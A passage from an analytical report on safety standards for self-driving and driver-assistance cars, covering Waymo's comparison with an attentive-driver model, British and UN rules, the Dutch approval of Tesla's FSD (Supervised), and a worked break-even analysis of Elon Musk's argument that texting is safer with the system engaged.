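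In the other 39 cases, it had to respond to someone else's mistake. In three of these, another vehicle hit it from behind, and it could do nothing to prevent the crash. In 20 others, it avoided a crash without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early. That left 16 emergencies in which to compare it with the attentive driver.

| Result in 16 simulated emergencies | Attentive driver (NIEON) | Waymo's system |
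|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 10 | 12 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 84% | 93% |

The attentive driver did very well, considering that the original crashes were all fatal, but even perfect attention does not prevent every crash. In all six of its collisions, another vehicle turned left across its path, and in three of them it had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

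The comparison between the two columns is weaker. A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be due to chance, and Waymo designed both the test and one of the competitors. The simulated human also takes over from Waymo's system at the start of the emergency, at the speed and position that system had chosen. In one case, this gave the simulated human a higher risk of injury than the original driver, who had been going slightly slower. The model is therefore a standard only for last-second reactions. The study cannot show whether a careful person would have slowed down sooner or later than Waymo's system.

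Scanlon and colleagues also distinguish an average reaction from an average crash rate. Someone who reacted to every emergency as well as the average person would probably crash much less than the average driver. Real drivers usually react well enough, but they are sometimes looking at a phone or half asleep, and many of their crashes happen at those times. "As good as an average driver" can therefore mean two different standards, and the one based on reactions is stricter.

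Before releasing its software, Waymo requires the system to do at least as well as NIEON, a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. The system must meet this standard across groups of similar scenarios, though not in every scenario, and Waymo (2022) reports that it does. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no human drives this well all the time, but they defend the standard by arguing that reasonable driving means being attentive and unimpaired.

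The same test would not be enough for driver assistance, because researchers would also have to simulate the driver supervising the system, including how often that driver looks away.

### Legal standards for self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles for self-driving cars. The principles must aim to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The first aim uses an attentive driver as the standard, and the second is close to the argument for using the average driver, so Parliament did not have to choose between them.

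"Careful and competent" describes a driver without giving a crash rate. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes that traffic laws are sometimes vague, that examiners test learners on only some of the rules, and that the authorities only occasionally check licensed drivers. It proposes scoring automated cars by type of situation, using competencies from the Highway Code and thresholds from data on very good driving. A standard with such thresholds would make no allowance for phone use.

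UN Regulation 157 uses a simulated driver for the same purpose. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on the motorway at up to 130 km/h, and it forbids them to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that a collision counts as preventable if a simulated "skilled and attentive human driver" would have avoided it. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes the regulation's two driver models, the fuzzy safety model and a Japanese model that relies on a reaction time. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the European Union's 2022 rules for Level 4 cars also refer to a competent and careful driver.

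Regulators who agree to use an attentive driver as the standard can still disagree about how well that driver should perform, and the driver model they choose affects which systems pass. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* reports that the results depend on the driver model, the pass criteria and how engineers describe each scenario. Scanlon and colleagues object to the fixed reaction times in the UN rules because they can make the standard too lenient in a sudden emergency and too strict in a gradual one.

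### The test for driver assistance

None of these standards applies to FSD (Supervised), because the law treats the human as the driver. The system instead falls under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. Tesla says its system is incompatible with parts of that regulation and asked for five exemptions. One would let the car start manoeuvres such as lane changes even after detecting that the driver is inattentive.

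According to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, European law allows exemptions for new technology if the maker shows that it is at least as safe and as good for the environment as the current requirements demand. The test therefore compares a new system with the existing rules for such systems, not with an average or attentive driver. The driver's attention still matters, because Traficom regards monitoring and intervention by the driver as the main way of controlling the system's risks.

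RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, granted provisional approval to FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026. In its first explanation, RDW said that strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". After a debate in the Dutch parliament on 16 June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* described it as "at least as safe as" those systems. The later claim is weaker and closer to the legal test.

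Neither version includes a claim that the system is safer than a human driving without it. If other driver-assistance systems do little to prevent crashes, as the IIHS research suggests, a system could be at least as safe as they are and still prevent none. RDW did say that driver assistance makes "a positive contribution to road safety" when people use it correctly. In April, ETSC asked for the evidence, particularly of benefits beyond those of the automatic braking and lane-keeping technology that the EU already requires. Whether the system adds to those features matters more to a buyer than how it compares with its rivals, because a new car will have them anyway.

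RDW's conclusion does not mention human drivers, but the evidence includes them. RDW compared data from test cars using FSD (Supervised) in Europe with data from recent Teslas without it, and Tesla's dossier uses manually driven Teslas as its baseline. The drivers in these comparison groups drove as they normally do, so the baseline is the ordinary Tesla driver, including any usual phone use.

RDW had data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system on, as well as more than 1,000 of its own test runs. That is far too little to compare crash rates, because human drivers would have had only about one collision over 1.8 million kilometres at the rate Tesla reports for manual driving in Europe. By the time of its second explanation, RDW also cited about 24 million kilometres by Dutch owners' cars "without any relevant incidents". This is more informative, because manual drivers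 would have had about 12 collisions over that distance, but RDW does not define a relevant incident.

The approval does not yet cover the whole EU. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that nearly a dozen countries have followed the Netherlands. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the bloc's population. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) reports that the responsible committee may vote on 15 December 2026 and that Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

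Regulators have had to decide whether to judge a car's speed by how people actually drive or by the legal limit. Tesla's system originally let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the limit it had detected. Tesla told Traficom, the Finnish agency, that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when others were speeding. Its dossier offers similar evidence from 708 samples in which the car exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. By that standard, a car drives acceptably if it speeds no more than the surrounding traffic does. Traficom was concerned that the setting also made deliberate speeding possible. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November 2026 RDW approved a request from Tesla to cut the margin to 10%.

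## The argument that drivers will text anyway

Elon Musk defends texting in a Tesla by arguing that people who are going to text at the wheel are better off doing it while FSD (Supervised) drives than while steering themselves. That is plausible for a driver who would have sent the same message anyway. The argument fails if the system leads people to text much more, and no published figures show how often that happens.

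### What Musk has said

Musk made the argument on a call with investors and analysts on 29 January 2025. An analyst complained that the system was boring because he never had to intervene, and asked whether Tesla might let drivers look away for about five seconds to use their phones. According to *Elon Musk claims full self driving is so advanced* (Gerut, 2025), Musk replied that people were switching to manual driving to check their messages "so the computer doesn't yell at them". He said they steered with their knees while they read, which was "significantly less safe" than taking their hands off the wheel with the system on. He was objecting to driver monitoring, which he thought was pushing people into a more dangerous way of checking their phones.

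Engadget's *Elon Musk says Tesla owners can 'text and drive' very soon* reports that, at the shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk said he expected to allow texting within "a month or two", once Tesla had looked at its safety data. Engadget took this as a promise of unsupervised, Level 4 driving. But Rogelberg reports that Musk also told shareholders the car was "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road", which suggests he was thinking of a more lenient monitor.

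On 4 December, a user of X who had been on the phone "for an extended period of time" asked Musk whether version 14.2.1 allowed texting. He replied that it did, "depending on context of surrounding traffic". That version was still a Level 2 system, so its users were legally driving, and Musk was now condoning their texting.

Sherman sums up his case in *Is texting behind the wheel of a self-driving Tesla crazy?* by saying he prefers texting with the software on, because texting is so common and Tesla says its cars are much safer. Tesla's claim of seven times fewer major collisions cannot support this, even if it were accurate, because it comes from driving that Tesla required people to supervise, and Tesla does not report a separate crash rate for drivers who were texting.

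### Whether Tesla allows it

Electrek's *Elon Musk claims Tesla FSD drivers can now text and drive* treated the December post as confirmation that the feature had arrived. But Reuters wrote in May 2026 that Tesla still had not approved texting. Both reports make sense if Musk meant that the monitor allowed texting, not that Tesla had approved it.

In *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving's ability to let you text and drive* (2025), the Tesla news site Teslarati describes trying version 14.2.1 on the day of Musk's post. The car let the driver use a phone without warnings in light traffic, but warned the driver to watch the road in heavy traffic. This was one informal test, but the result matches what Musk had said.

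Tesla's Model Y manual at the time, however, told drivers, "Do not use handheld devices while using Autopilot features", and said that the screen would show a reminder if the cabin camera detected one. Tesla's American Model S manual counts FSD (Supervised) among these features and requires "a fully attentive driver". An earlier Tesla manual also required hands on the wheel. Tesla has since dropped that rule but still requires drivers to pay attention.

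In the European edition of the Model Y manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that driver monitoring may miss an inattentive driver, and that "the absence of a warning does not mean it is safe or acceptable" to stop paying attention. Under that rule, someone who texts for ten minutes without a warning is still misusing the system.

Tesla has also changed how strict the monitor is. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Confirms Reduced Driver Monitoring on FSD v13.2.9* describes a loosening in May 2025. By June 2026, Tesla was tightening the monitoring again, according to a Teslarati writer who tested version 14.3.3 and got two warnings while adjusting the navigation. Tesla can suspend a driver's access to the system after five violations, so a habit allowed under one version could lead to a suspension under the next.

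Osmonbekov reported on 24 November 2026 that Tesla was rolling out another version and still required the driver to watch the road. As of December 2026, Tesla does not appear to have authorised texting, although its software has sometimes let drivers do it.

The American regulator, NHTSA, has asked Tesla to explain the contradiction. By April 2026, it had escalated an investigation into how FSD handles glare, fog and dust, and on 2 July it sent Tesla new questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) lists 15 public statements, including Musk's December post. Tesla must explain whether each one is accurate, whether it implies more automation than the system has, and whether the company plans to correct it. NHTSA also asked for a list of every activity Tesla considers acceptable while the system is on, and for its data on how quickly drivers react when they have to intervene.

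NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) later gave Tesla six more weeks to answer eight of the 24 requests. The requests about the post and acceptable activities were not among the eight, so those answers were still due on 12 August. A complete answer would have to include Tesla's position on texting, although NHTSA has not ruled on texting by asking these questions.

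### Who is liable

Texting at the wheel is illegal in 49 states, the District of Columbia and the US territories, according to EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025). Montana is the exception, and Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Tells Tesla Owners To Text And Drive* notes that many of its counties and towns have their own bans. These laws still apply when driver assistance is on, because the person supervising a Level 2 system is still the driver. They apply even if Musk makes Tesla's driver monitoring more lenient.

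The driver therefore gets the ticket. EVXL also expects Tesla to refuse responsibility if someone crashes while texting, and Tesla's manuals give it grounds to refuse by making the driver responsible at all times.

A court may still hold the company partly liable. In August 2025, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot. Sherman reports that the jury found, in part, that Tesla had not done enough to track whether drivers were paying attention or to keep them from using the system on unsuitable roads. Tesla appealed, blaming a reckless driver. Sherman adds that the United States has no clear rules on how far carmakers must go to keep drivers attentive. If a driver crashes while texting, a lawyer could cite Musk's post as evidence that Tesla encouraged it, and Tesla could use the manual in its defense.

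### Comparing all the driving

Musk compares texting with the system on to texting without it. The comparison also has to include the time when drivers are not on the phone if it is meant to show whether the system reduces crashes overall.

Let q be the share of assisted driving that people spend on the phone. Their average crash rate with the system on is

(1 − q) × rate off the phone + q × rate on the phone

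The same formula gives the average for manual driving, using the share and two rates for that kind of driving. The system helps if its average is lower than the manual average.

Suppose, for illustration, that manual drivers crash at a rate of 1 when off the phone and 3 when on it, and that they are on it 4.5% of the time. Their average is 0.955 × 1 + 0.045 × 3, or 1.09. If the system lowered the two rates to 0.8 and 2.0, and drivers used their phones no more than before, their average with the system on would be about 0.85, or 22% below the manual average.

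That benefit shrinks as phone use rises. The assisted average is 0.8 + 1.2q, which reaches 1.09 when q is about 24%. Beyond that point, drivers crash more with the system than without it, even though the system makes texting a third less dangerous. The assisted average reaches 1, the rate for a manual driver who never touches a phone, when q is about 17%. On a half-hour drive, 24% is a little over seven minutes of phone use, and 17% is about five.

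The crash rate for people who text with the system on is the least certain of these figures. The table varies that rate and keeps the other figures the same.

| Crash rate on the phone, system on | Break-even phone use, against the average manual driver | Break-even phone use, against a phone-free driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 73% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 24% | 17% |
| 3.0 | 13% | 9% |
| 5.0 | 7% | 5% |
| 8.0 | 4% | 3% |

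At a rate of 1.2, drivers could text for most of the trip and still crash less than they do now. At 8.0, the system would do harm even if nobody used a phone more than before. A rate of 8.0 is ten times the rate for assisted drivers who are off the phone, the same ratio as in the earlier example, where attentive supervisors miss 1 of every 100 errors and texting ones miss 10.

Most of the system's benefit in this example comes from the time when drivers are not on the phone. With phone use at 4.5%, that time accounts for 0.191 of the 0.236 fall in the average. A system can therefore be well worth having even if letting drivers text makes it worse.

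### Replaced and added phone use

Tesla already sells the system, so the practical question is whether drivers would crash less often if its monitor allowed texting. As Musk says, some people switch the system off to text when the monitor is strict. A lenient monitor would let them text with the system on, but it would let everyone else do so too.

On the same invented rates, moving a mile of texting from manual to assisted driving lowers the crash rate on that mile by 1, from 3 to 2. A mile of new texting, by someone who would otherwise have been supervising the car, raises the rate by 1.2, from 0.8 to 2. Permitting texting during assisted driving therefore reduces crashes only if it adds fewer than five miles of new texting for every six miles it moves.

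This is slightly unfair to Musk, because people who switch the system off to text probably leave it off for a while. Suppose each mile of manual texting comes with five more miles of manual driving. Keeping the system on for all six would save 2 instead of 1, and there would still be a net benefit as long as each mile moved led to less than about 1.7 miles of new texting.

On the other hand, the manual rate of 3 favors his argument. The better-supported estimate for phone use is about 1.8 times the rate of other driving. If texting with the system on still had a rate of 2, moving a text from manual to assisted driving would not lower the rate for that mile. The break-even share of phone use against the average driver would also fall from 24% to about 20%.

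The table multiplies the invented rates by the minutes in the earlier example, in which a driver texts for one minute of a half-hour drive, or for ten minutes with the system on. The calculation assumes a constant speed.

| Half-hour drive | Minutes of texting | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Manual throughout | 1 | 32.0 |
| System on, switched off for the text | 1 | 26.2 |
| System on throughout, texting no more than before | 1 | 25.2 |
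| System on throughout, texting more | 10 | 36.0 |

Permission lowers the risk from 26.2 to 25.2, or about 4%, if the driver texts no more than before. But if the driver texts for ten minutes, permission raises the risk by 37% and makes the trip more dangerous than driving manually throughout.

### The missing numbers

Musk gave no figure for how many drivers switch the system off to text. The enthusiast site Not a Tesla App, which reports owners' experiences, supports him by claiming that the warnings lead "most drivers" to turn FSD off and type their destination while driving manually. But typing an address on the car's screen is different from texting on a phone. Some drivers surely do turn the system off to text, but neither source shows how common this is.

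Tesla could find out whether drivers switch the system off to text by counting how often the cabin camera detects a phone in the minute after a driver switches it off. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent for an investigation into traffic violations, NHTSA asked how many miles people drove while the system was suspended. That figure would give some idea of how much manual driving strict monitoring causes, but not of how much drivers text during it.

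The amount of new texting is just as uncertain. Youssef Kamal, a Tesla owner in New Jersey, told Sherman that he often checks his messages on his highway commute while using an enhanced version of Autopilot, despite the car's warnings and a recent near-accident. Geoff Perlman, who was trying FSD in Texas, said it impressed him, but he kept his phone down because staring at a phone on the highway "seems crazy". Kamal might text just as much in an ordinary car, but if permission persuaded people like Perlman to start, all their texting would be new.

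Field trials have found that drivers do more things unrelated to driving once they are used to driver assistance, though the evidence on phones is mixed. Those drivers were instructed to pay attention, so the trials cannot show what would happen if the carmaker told them they could text. Senator Markey's office argues in a letter that Tesla's safety claims may affect how people use the system. If so, a statement like Musk's could increase texting even though the manual forbids it.

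The harm from unsupervised failures is the hardest quantity to estimate, because attentive drivers prevent many of the crashes that would reveal it. Two former Tesla employees told Reuters that they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. Reuters did not see the videos. If the descriptions are accurate, Tesla counts those incidents as miles without a collision, but some would have been collisions if the driver had been reading a message.

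The day before Musk's post about texting, NHTSA wrote to Tesla about 62 complaints and 14 crash reports that might involve FSD running red lights, entering oncoming lanes or misusing turn lanes. It asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. That is very close to the information required for the break-even calculation, because texting can lead to a crash only when the system fails in a way that an attentive driver would have caught.

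In its visibility investigation, NHTSA is examining nine crashes in which drivers may not have realised that poor visibility had impaired FSD, or that they were supposed to intervene. Sun glare and fog can occur on an almost empty road, so "context of surrounding traffic" is not enough to judge when looking away is safe. Musk's condition could still lower the risk of texting if light traffic means fewer hazards, but no published crash data show by how much.

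Tesla's robotaxis offer some evidence, since they use related software and nobody sits in the driver's seat. Osmonbekov cites 14 crashes in 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles, and puts this at about eight times the rate for American drivers. That comparison probably mixes minor bumps with police-reported crashes. The robotaxi rate is about 2.5 times the National Safety Council's figure of one crash of any kind per driver every 141,000 miles. The cars drove in a city, and human monitors watched many of the trips, so the result is a poor estimate of what would happen if a private owner were texting, but it does give a reason to doubt that supervision has become unnecessary.

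Tesla could test the argument by giving randomly chosen owners a more lenient monitor and counting all their crashes, whether or not the system was on. That count would include crashes from the texting during manual driving that Musk wants to prevent and from the new texting that his critics fear. Tolerating an illegal act for an experiment would be hard to defend. But Tesla has already changed the monitor's strictness for ordinary customers, so it could at least compare crash rates among owners who received those updates at different times.

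### The replies of safety groups

Michael Brooks, who runs the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, told Sherman that Tesla was essentially going to "allow their drivers to break the law". He is right about the law, but Musk starts from the fact that people already break it. Roadside observers saw 4.5% of American drivers handling a device in 2024, although most states had banned texting long before. A warning makes the trip more dangerous if it only leads the driver to switch to manual driving and text anyway.

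Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, would allow distraction only after independent assurances that the car can do all of the driving. This is roughly the line between driver assistance and an automated driving system. Musk could reply that allowing no texting until then leaves people texting in manual cars for years. That is the best answer to her, but it works only if there are many such people compared with those who would start texting, and Tesla has not shown that there are.

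NHTSA has objected to similar reasoning about tired drivers. In 2025, a Tesla feature recommended FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy. A drowsy person may well be safer with the car steering than without it. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Tesla that the feature could promote the system to people unable to supervise it and encourage them to rely on it too much. The agency had already complained in May 2024 about seven posts on X that showed disengaged drivers using FSD, according to Bloomberg News' *NHTSA Warned Tesla Months Before Self-Driving Probe*. In both cases, it was partly concerned about how many more people would stop paying attention.

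In Europe, ETSC asked the Dutch vehicle authority about held phones. It also asked whether drivers must have both hands ready or only one, and how much hands-off driving slows their reactions. These questions bear on Musk's proposal because Tesla can allow phones in light traffic and forbid them in heavy traffic only if the car reliably recognises a phone and the driver can put it down and take over in time when the traffic changes.

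Instead of allowing texting, Tesla could keep drivers from switching FSD off to text by having the camera warn them about phones during manual driving too. Turning FSD off would then no longer stop the warnings. Some drivers would cover the camera or complain, but the change would address the behaviour that Musk described in January 2025 without encouraging anyone else to text.

Tesla has since moved in a similar direction. *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving* (Lambert, 2026) describes a September 2026 feature that lets FSD take control to avoid a collision when a human is driving. According to Tesla's release note, which the forum user eastexsteve (2026) reposted in *Tesla's latest software update is a biggie*, the feature can also engage when the car detects that a manual driver is not attentive enough, for example while reaching towards the back seat, or may have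 switched FSD off by accident. It is available in the United States on several models with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer.

If this feature works, it makes texting in manual mode less dangerous, which weakens the case for allowing texting with FSD on. Suppose it lowers the crash rate for manual texting from 3 to 2.5. Moving a mile of texting to assisted driving then reduces crash risk by 0.5 instead of 1, while a mile of new texting still adds 1.2. Allowing texting would reduce crashes only if it added fewer than five miles of new texting for every 12 it moved to assisted driving, half the previous limit.
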